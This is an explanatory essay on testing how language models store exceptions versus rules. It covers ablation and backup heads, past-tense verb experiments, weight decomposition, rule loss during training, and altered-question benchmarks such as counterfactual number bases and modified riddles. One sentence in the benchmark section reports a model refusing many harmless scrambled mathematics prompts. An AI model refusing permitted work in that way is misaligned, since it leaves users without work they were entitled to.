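Gong and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 Small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model produce "Mary". The model normally favors "Mary" over "John" by 2.57 on a logarithmic scale, and removing all three heads changes this by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

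To find such backups, Gong and colleagues compared each head's importance before and after they removed the main set:

growth = effect of removing the head when the main set is gone − effect when it is present

This measure ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. With the random sets matched for damage, the figure was about 40%, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced.

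Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on after damage. In their account, these components normally counteract the main signal, and do so less as it weakens. On the GPT-2 task above, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved this way. Most of their evidence comes from a single task, judging statements true or false, so it is unclear how general the explanation is. In either account, removing a set of components can make it seem less important than it is.

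Dual-route theory implies that a model could produce "walked" either from memory or by rule, so losing one route might do little harm, while losing both should do much more harm than the two separate losses added together. Invented verbs have no stored past tense, and the rule gives the wrong answer for irregular verbs, so these verbs can reveal the loss of a single route. Even irregular verbs may survive some damage to memory, though, because models can often recall a fact by more than one path.

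### Activity the model would never produce

An ablation can also create behaviour that isn't evidence of how the intact model works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often push activity outside its natural range. This may be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that the unusual activity can also activate a hidden pathway, which produces the expected behaviour in a way the model never normally does. The paper adds that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions worked through the model's normal pathways.

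A lesion might make a model write "goed" because it causes unusual activity that happens to raise the probability of "ed", not because the model has lost "went". One precaution is to replace the model's activity with activity from another real sentence, as in activation patching. Grant and colleagues adapted a training penalty that keeps the altered activity closer to the natural range. Neither method guarantees that the result reflects a mechanism the model normally uses, so it is worth checking whether different kinds of intervention give the same result.

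### An experiment on verbs

An experiment could use past-tense verbs, which keep the subject matter constant, and have the model complete sentence pairs like those given to patients, such as "Today I drink tea. Yesterday I ...". The researcher would compare the probabilities of the whole words "drank", "drinked" and "drink", and also let the model write freely. The researcher should not ask directly for a past tense, since models may answer such questions differently.

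The verbs need careful matching:

- **Frequency.** The test should use regular and irregular verbs of similar, middling frequency in the model's own training text, which is public for models such as OLMo.
- **Tokens.** The test should compare irregular verbs with one-token regular forms like "walked", and invented verbs with forms like "jump" + "ed". The invented stems could be new tokens, like those that Kim and Lee used for nouns.
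- **Families.** "Drink" and "sink" should be in the same half of the verbs, so that a component found with one half cannot pass the test on the other just because it responds to a familiar sound.

The experiment would then have four steps:

1. With the first half of the verbs, find a "memory set" of components whose removal harms irregular verbs and spares invented ones, and a "rule set" whose removal does the reverse. The search should include combinations of neurons as well as single neurons.
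2. Weaken each set by several amounts and test the model on the second half. Do the same with random sets matched for damage.
3. Look for components that have become more important since the damage, and remove those too.
4. Repeat the experiment on models trained from different random starting points.

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) show why the second half must differ in more than its individual items. They gave three models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog", with "cat" as the alternative. They then searched for a combination of activity that controlled which word the model chose, and found one that could switch the answer between "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly, even for questions left out of the search. It almost never worked when the words were "fox" and "owl". Testing only on new questions with "dog" and "cat" as the answers would have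 made it look like a general mechanism for choosing answers, when it was tied to those two words.

The small number of irregular verbs limits what the experiment could detect. McClelland and Patterson count 181. If 60 of them were left for the final test, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The experiment could detect a 30-point difference between two groups of that size, but not a 5-point difference.

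### What each theory predicts

If the search succeeds in finding two such sets, the theories make these predictions for the second half of the verbs:

| Normal answer | Dual-route: memory set removed | Dual-route: rule set removed | Single-route: memory set removed | Single-route: rule set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "drank" | "drinked" | No change | Mostly "drinked" | Some errors |
| "kept" | "keeped" | No change | Fewer errors than for "drank" | More errors than for "drank" |
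| "walked" | No change | No change if stored, otherwise errors | Slightly worse | Worse |
| "wugged" | No change | Errors such as "wug" | Slightly worse | Much worse |

The most telling result would be the kind of error the model makes after the memory set is removed. In dual-route theory, the rule applies whenever memory fails, so "went" should become "goed", while invented verbs should be unaffected. General damage should instead produce a mixture of errors, such as "go", an unrelated verb or nonsense. "Goed" is rare in ordinary text, so a model that starts to write it regularly is probably applying a general pattern. But the damage might instead raise the probability of "ed" after any verb, as Blackwell's direction may have done. To test for this, the experiment should include sentences that need the present tense, such as "Every day I ...". If the damaged model is applying the past-tense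 rule, it should not add "-ed" there.

Even this result would not rule out the single-route theory, because damaged single networks can also lose irregular verbs while mostly sparing regular ones. A better test is to compare "kept" with "drank" after removing the rule set. Both belong to families of similar verbs, but only "kept" resembles a regular past tense. A single network should therefore lose more accuracy on "kept" than on "drank", whereas a model that retrieves both words whole should still produce both.

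The single-route predictions are a matter of degree, so they are harder to refute. Before the test, a researcher should decide how large a drop in performance on invented verbs would count against separate routes.

### A ceiling effect and a real crossover

Differences in task difficulty can look like a selective loss. In this hypothetical example, each kind of verb has a strength, and the model's accuracy on that kind is 1 / (1 + e^(−strength)). Before ablation, the strengths are 5 for regular verbs, 2 for irregular verbs and 1 for made-up verbs.

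| | Regular | Irregular | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 99% | 88% | 73% |
| One shared mechanism weakened | 95% | 50% | 27% |
| Memory set removed | 99% | 12% | 73% |
| Rule set removed | 73% | 88% | 12% |

In the second row, the damage reduces every strength by 2. Irregular verbs lose 38 percentage points and regular verbs only 4, because regular verbs start with more strength than they need to stay near 100%. Damage that reduced every strength by 5 would bring regular verbs down to 50% too, which is one reason to test lesions of several sizes.

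Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the same problem with a 100-kilometre journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. The two changes are therefore equal when measured in speed but not in time. Following Geoff Loftus's 1978 argument, they explain that a change of scale can remove any such difference unless the results cross over.

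The last two rows of the table do show a crossover. Accuracy is lower on irregular verbs than on invented ones with the memory set removed, and higher with the rule set removed. Stretching or squeezing the accuracy scale cannot change which kind of verb scores higher in either row.

Even so, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) point out in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. Suppose one dial controls how strongly a model favours "-ed". Turning it up would produce "drinked", and turning it down would produce "wug" instead of "wugged". If removing the memory set only turned this dial up, accuracy on invented verbs should rise above 73%, whereas dual-route theory predicts no change. The intact model must therefore get some invented verbs wrong, or accuracy could not rise.

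Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a reversed association, in which two scores rise or fall together in some comparisons and move in opposite directions in others. A single underlying factor cannot produce this if each score always rises, or always falls, as that factor increases. The hypothetical results pass this test. Removing the memory set from the intact model lowers accuracy on irregular verbs and leaves accuracy on invented verbs unchanged, and removing the rule set does the reverse. But the test depends on precise measurement, since a small rise in accuracy could easily look like no change. A reversed association would also show only that more than one factor varies, not that one is a memory and the other a rule.

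### Extending the test to facts

Facts have no obvious equivalent of "goed", so a researcher would first have to measure the model's default. If the model usually gives "German" as the mother tongue of invented people with German-sounding names, three kinds of name would correspond to the three kinds of verb:

- Angela Merkel, whose name suggests the right answer, is like a regular verb.
- An American with a German surname, whose name suggests the wrong answer, is like an irregular verb.
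- An invented person with a German-sounding name is like an invented verb.

If a lesion removes only stored facts, the model should start to answer "German" for the American, an error similar to turning "went" into "goed". Its answers about Merkel and the invented person should stay the same. The lesion might instead stop the model from recognising the American without erasing the facts, as suppressing the Obama neuron seems to do. Testing several facts about each person would help distinguish these cases, because a failure of recognition should affect every fact about that person.

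Where names give no clue, matched statements can help. Ahmad and colleagues took true statements, replaced only the answer with another of the same type, and had models judge each version true or false. This controls for wording and subject matter without requiring a default answer. However, one or two neurons in each model accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the judgement, for facts of many kinds. These neurons probably carry the judgement itself, so removing them could stop a model from answering without affecting what it has stored. A researcher would need to test the same facts in another format.

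To test the other half of the dissociation, the researcher could use questions whose answers appear in the prompt, although copying an answer is simpler than applying a rule learned in training.

### Splitting weights without task labels

All these experiments label items as stored or rule-following before searching for the parts of the model that handle each kind. The search may then find whatever parts best fit those labels, even if the model is organised differently. Dividing the model into parts first, without using the labels, would avoid this problem.

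*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) describes such a method, developed at Goodfire. The method splits each table of weights into many simple parts, each of which reads one direction of activity and writes another. It trains these parts to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible being necessary at any point in a text. Removing any combination of the unnecessary parts should leave the output unchanged.

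The last condition covers parts that cancel out. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both might seem unnecessary in a simple test. Removing only one would show that the model uses them. During training, the method therefore tries random combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts and also searches for the combination that is most harmful to remove. This should help expose opposing parts, such as those Ahmad and colleagues describe.

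Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 parts in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Many attention parts were spread across several heads, so removing whole heads would not have isolated them.

A researcher could give such a model the verb sentences afterwards and record which parts it needs to produce each past tense. If the routes are separate, one group of parts would be needed for "drank" and "kept" but not "wugged", and another for "wugged" but not the other two. If "kept" needed parts from both groups, that would favour the single-route theory. The parts might also form a continuous range, from those needed for one verb to those needed for nearly all of them, as the components for arithmetic seem to. The researcher would then remove the groups and check for the errors predicted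 in the table.

The method cannot yet settle the question. With only the necessary parts left in place, the small model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. The missing performance could include rare words and exceptions, which matter most here. A longer search for harmful combinations also broke the model's output completely. The training penalises parts that are needed often, which favours narrow ones. Braun and colleagues found that allowing up to four times as many parts did not lead the method to use more of them, which is some evidence that the divisions are not produced by the method itself. But a part that serves only "drank" would be more convincing if a method without that penalty found it too.

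## Predicting where a model will fail

Outsiders can't remove parts of the strongest language models to see which abilities are lost, because the companies behind those models keep the weights private, but they can study the models' mistakes. The two theories of the past tense predict somewhat different mistakes, although both make the best-known prediction.

### The errors each theory predicts

A model with two routes should wrongly apply the rule to rare exceptions, as a child does when saying "holded", because the rule takes over when memory fails. The rule should work as well on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones. Further training on the exceptions should correct these errors and change nothing else.

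A single graded system should also regularise rare exceptions, since its answers depend on frequency and similarity, so these errors can't show which theory is right. Other cases are more useful:

| Case | Two separate routes | One graded system |
|---|---|---|
| Rare exception | The rule's answer | Usually the common pattern's answer, sometimes a similar exception's |
| Regular item that resembles exceptions | Correct | Sometimes treated as an exception |
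| New item with no close neighbours in training | Correct | Less reliable than a new item with close neighbours |
| Extra training on exceptions | Only the exceptions change | Similar regular items may get worse |

The second row is less decisive than it looks, because the associative memory in Pinker's version of dual-route theory can also produce forms like "splung". Such a memory could cause the opposite error to "goed", with a stored answer blocking a rule. A model asked a slightly altered version of a famous question might retrieve the original answer when the rule could have given the right one. Altered questions can reveal this error, but a model may also fail them because it never learned the rule. Usually, we can distinguish these causes only by looking at which wrong answer the model gave.

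### A rare class of Japanese verbs

Most Japanese verbs that end in "-eru" form the past tense by replacing "-ru" with "-ta", so "taberu" (eat) becomes "tabeta". A few take "-tta" instead, as when "shaberu" (chat) becomes "shabetta". In hiragana, a Japanese script that spells out sounds, the difference is one small character.

For *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, Wen Zhang trained two small transformers on Japanese past tenses in hiragana. Over five training runs, each got about 97% of the test verbs right. The exceptional "-eru" verbs made up 0.9% of the data (37 of 3,958 verbs) but 30% of one network's errors and 43% of the other's. The usual mistake was to follow the common pattern and leave out the small character, as in "akirekaeta" for "akirekaetta" (was shocked). Zhang's earlier paper, *Mind Your Moras* (2026), found that two such networks did poorly on overlapping sets of verbs, so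 the errors probably come more from the data than from either network's design.

The networks had no memory of these verbs, so these errors don't show a rule taking over from a weak memory, although they look that way. The second network's test verbs never occurred in its training data, and the same should be true of the first, because each verb has only one entry. A Japanese speaker who met "shaberu" for the first time in hiragana could not be sure of its past tense either. Similar verbs are a poor guide, because about half of the 37 exceptions end in "-kaeru" or "-gaeru", but so do regular verbs such as "kangaeru" (think), whose past tense is "kangaeta".

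The networks also made the reverse mistake of adding an unwanted small character, as in "okitta" for "okita" (got up). These mistakes made up between 13% and 18% of their errors and were mostly in regular verbs. A graded system should make such errors, but a uniform rule should not unless an associative memory interferes with it.

Zhang also removed classes of verb from the training data to see whether they were disrupting the rest. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of wrong answers, on a test of just under 400 verbs:

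| Verbs removed | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 |
| Exceptional "-eru" verbs | 4 | 1 |
| Exceptional "-iru" verbs | 4 | 7 |
| All irregular verbs | 4 | 4 |

For the first network, removing the rare "-eru" class helped no more than removing all the irregular verbs, contrary to the conclusion of *When Irregularity Helps* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang also removed the same verbs from the test, which improves the score even if the network learns nothing better. The rare class accounted for two of the first network's original eight errors and three of the second's nine. On all the other verbs, the first network made two fewer errors after the removal and the second made five fewer. Each condition ran only once, and retraining the same network typically changed its total by about three errors. The second network's result is therefore only a hint that learning the exceptions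 interfered with the regular verbs, as would be expected in a graded system.

*When Irregularity Helps* reports a larger gain for the first network, to 99.98%. That score is impossible, because even one error on this test lowers the score by a quarter of a percentage point. The later paper's figure of 98.98% is probably correct.

### A rule that a model learned and then lost

A model can also fail on a rule it once followed. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained transformers with 11.5 million parameters and tested them throughout training on openings such as "Sue cried because". The rule is to use "she" after a girl's name, but the web text they trained on generally favors "he". By step 925 of 4,400, one model preferred "she" on 94% of the test items. By step 3,500 it scored close to zero, although the training text still contained the evidence for the rule. It still chose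 "he" after "Tom cried because", where the rule and the general preference agree.

The paper's title refers to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it gets new ones right. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) predicted that a network could also go back from the general solution to memorising if training continued on too few examples, because memorising them would then be more efficient. Li and Sreedhar's data did not shrink, but a more common pattern displaced the rule. If we compare this with the past tense, "he" is like "-ed", and "she" after a girl's name is like a family of irregular verbs.

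The web-trained models seem to have lost the rule, rather than kept it hidden as the networks that Liu and Lu trained on modular addition did. Li and Sreedhar tried to read the name's gender from the model's activity as it predicted the pronoun, and their success fell towards chance in the web-trained models. In models that kept the rule, a single attention head in the last layer accounted for most of the preference for "she". Models that lost the rule had no such head.

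Whether the rule survived depended on how often the text showed it winning. It survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories in which "she" follows a girl's name about eight times as often as "he". It survived in none of the runs on web text. The two collections differ in many other ways, so the better evidence comes from edits to one of them. Li and Sreedhar changed "an" to "a" before vowels in a growing share of the TinyStories text and left everything else alone:

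| Cases of "an" for each case of "a" before a vowel | Accuracy at choosing "an" |
|---|---|
| 23.4 (unedited) | 96% |
| 0.92 | 67% |
| 0.47 | 49% |
| 0.32 | 29% |
| 0.11 | 13% |
| 0 | 0% |

The last row is unsurprising, since training without any examples of "an apple" gives a model no basis for writing it. The gradual decline in the rows above it is also expected if associations compete. But accuracy on pronouns, negation and irregular past tenses stayed within five percentage points of the original.

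Restoring a lost rule was much harder. Li and Sreedhar added examples of "she" after girls' names to the web text, at up to three times the density in TinyStories, but no run recovered the rule. The added names differed from those in the test, so the model had to generalise. When they put all the extra examples before the point of collapse, one run reached 100% but lost the rule again after the examples stopped.

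The restoration experiment covered only one rule, with three runs per condition. Of the 34 predictions that were recorded in advance and could be scored, 12 were wrong, including those about how much evidence a rule needs to survive. The same rise and fall appeared in the smallest public Pythia models but not in those with 410 million parameters or more, so the largest current models may never lose a rule this common, though they could still lose rarer ones.

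### Familiar tasks with changed conditions

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the conditions of 11 tasks that language models did well. One task was two-digit addition in other number bases. In base 9, "10" means nine, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. GPT-4's accuracy was:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request to reason in steps | 82% | 23% | 100% | 38% | 63% |
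| Reasoning in steps | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Reasoning in steps, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88% | 99.9% | 87% | 89% |

GPT-4 could name the next number in each base at least 90% of the time, so it could interpret the instructions. It did much worse in base 9 than in base 8, even though base 9 is closer to base 10. Wu and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since bases 8 and 16 are more common.

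Sixteen examples cannot contain the answers to a thousand new sums, so the large improvement suggests that GPT-4 could already do most of the procedure but did not use it reliably. The scores do not measure how often it gave the base-10 answer, which would be the counterpart of "goed". Small reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, now handle the change of base explicitly. In examples from *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), models add 66 and 50 in base 7 by noting that 6 + 5 is eleven, or one seven and four left over, and reach the correct answer, 146.

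To build GSM-Symbolic, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) made 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, changing the names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as evidence that models lack genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which accounted for the change in about half of those eight.

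The failures had different causes. One small model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the new versions when it wrote a program and a computer did the calculations, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. For two other models, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. Their reanalysis undermines the general claim, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, chance alone can easily move a score by four percentage points. Writing programs helped phi-2, but *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found it the least robust method on GSM-Symbolic, because a computer will run a program even if it misrepresents the problem.

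### Wrong answers that reveal their source

New names and numbers make a memorised answer useless, but they don't show whether the model tried to use it. Riddles can test this better. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Sunday" to "Monday", so the timing no longer needs explaining. They gave 30 pairs of original and altered riddles to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

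| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. The models may have recalled the original answer, or they may have learned a general habit of treating anything riddle-like as a riddle. To distinguish these explanations, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and measured how closely their continuations matched the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that recall overrode an easy inference in at least some cases. However, the models answered without extended reasoning, which might have corrected many of these errors.

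Reasoning does not always help. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes models, including OpenAI's o3, that understood a changed condition in a well-known problem but still solved the familiar version. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports results on trap questions, each of which looks like a standard calculation but breaks one of the standard method's assumptions. Reasoning narrowed the gap on these questions for every model but never closed it. On the clearest trap, seven of nine model set-ups returned exactly the wrong numbers that the researchers had calculated in advance using the standard method.

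These calculation errors have almost the opposite cause to the riddle errors, in which a memorised exception displaced ordinary reasoning. Here a common method displaced the treatment that an unusual case required, which is closer to the error in "goed". Neither theory of the past tense is needed to explain this, since a student who forgets when a formula applies would make the same mistake.

Other recent tests leave the cause open:

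- *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered the clues in puzzles about unfamiliar languages. Models sometimes gave answers that could not follow from the new clues. They may have memorised the published solution or fallen back on patterns from widely used languages.
- *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) disguised famous probability puzzles. Scores fell by more than 20% on average, although some of the stronger models recognised the originals.
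- *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models to work out the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but none came close to a perfect score. Answering such questions takes so many steps that a low score says little about memory.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models cope with unusual text, but it cannot rule out recall. It scrambles problems from a mathematics competition, for example by reversing the words, and gives the models instructions for unscrambling them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro coped well, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts and some open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Because the scrambling did not change the answers, a model that recognised a problem could still recall its published solution.

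### Using the predictions

A useful altered question makes the familiar answer wrong, and the test's designer should write down that answer beforehand. If a model gives it repeatedly, the model is probably relying on a stored answer or a familiar method. If its errors are scattered, it may lack the rule or have trouble with the arithmetic. The altered question must also be no harder than the original. This is easy to get wrong, as in GSM-Symbolic, where the altered questions had larger numbers.

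Test designers should include enough examples of rare classes and report the results for each class separately. A test set made from a tenth of Zhang's data would contain about four of the exceptional "-eru" verbs, so a network could get every one wrong and still score 99%. Averages can also hide much larger differences than they show. Across both kinds of riddle, the models averaged 67.9% and people 65.8%, although the models failed on one kind and people on the other.

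Riddle pairs could also show whether an attempt to remove memorised text has worked. If a stored answer blocks ordinary reasoning, removing it should lower accuracy on the original riddle and raise it on the altered one. Similarly, when Merullo and colleagues edited image classifiers to remove memorised wrong labels, the classifiers began to give the true ones. If accuracy falls on both versions of the riddle, the edit has probably damaged more than the stored answer. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) claims that networks forget selected data better after grokking, which would make sense if they then depend less on individual examples.

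Filtering out documents before training carries a different risk. Li and Sreedhar warn that the model could also lose a rare rule if those documents held much of the evidence for it. They could not restore a lost rule by adding examples, so it would be safer to count the examples of important rules before filtering. Developers should also repeat their tests on the finished model, because an early score, such as the 94% a test at step 925 would have shown for the pronoun rule, may not last.

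Wu and colleagues found that models which did better under the usual conditions generally did better under the altered ones too. A score on familiar questions therefore helps to show which model is stronger, but it is a less reliable guide to how well either will do on new cases. To predict that, a tester needs results from more and less familiar versions of the task, such as common and uncommon number bases. If accuracy stays level as the cases become less familiar, the model is probably applying a rule that will carry over. If accuracy falls steadily, the model will do worse on unfamiliar cases than its score on familiar ones suggests.
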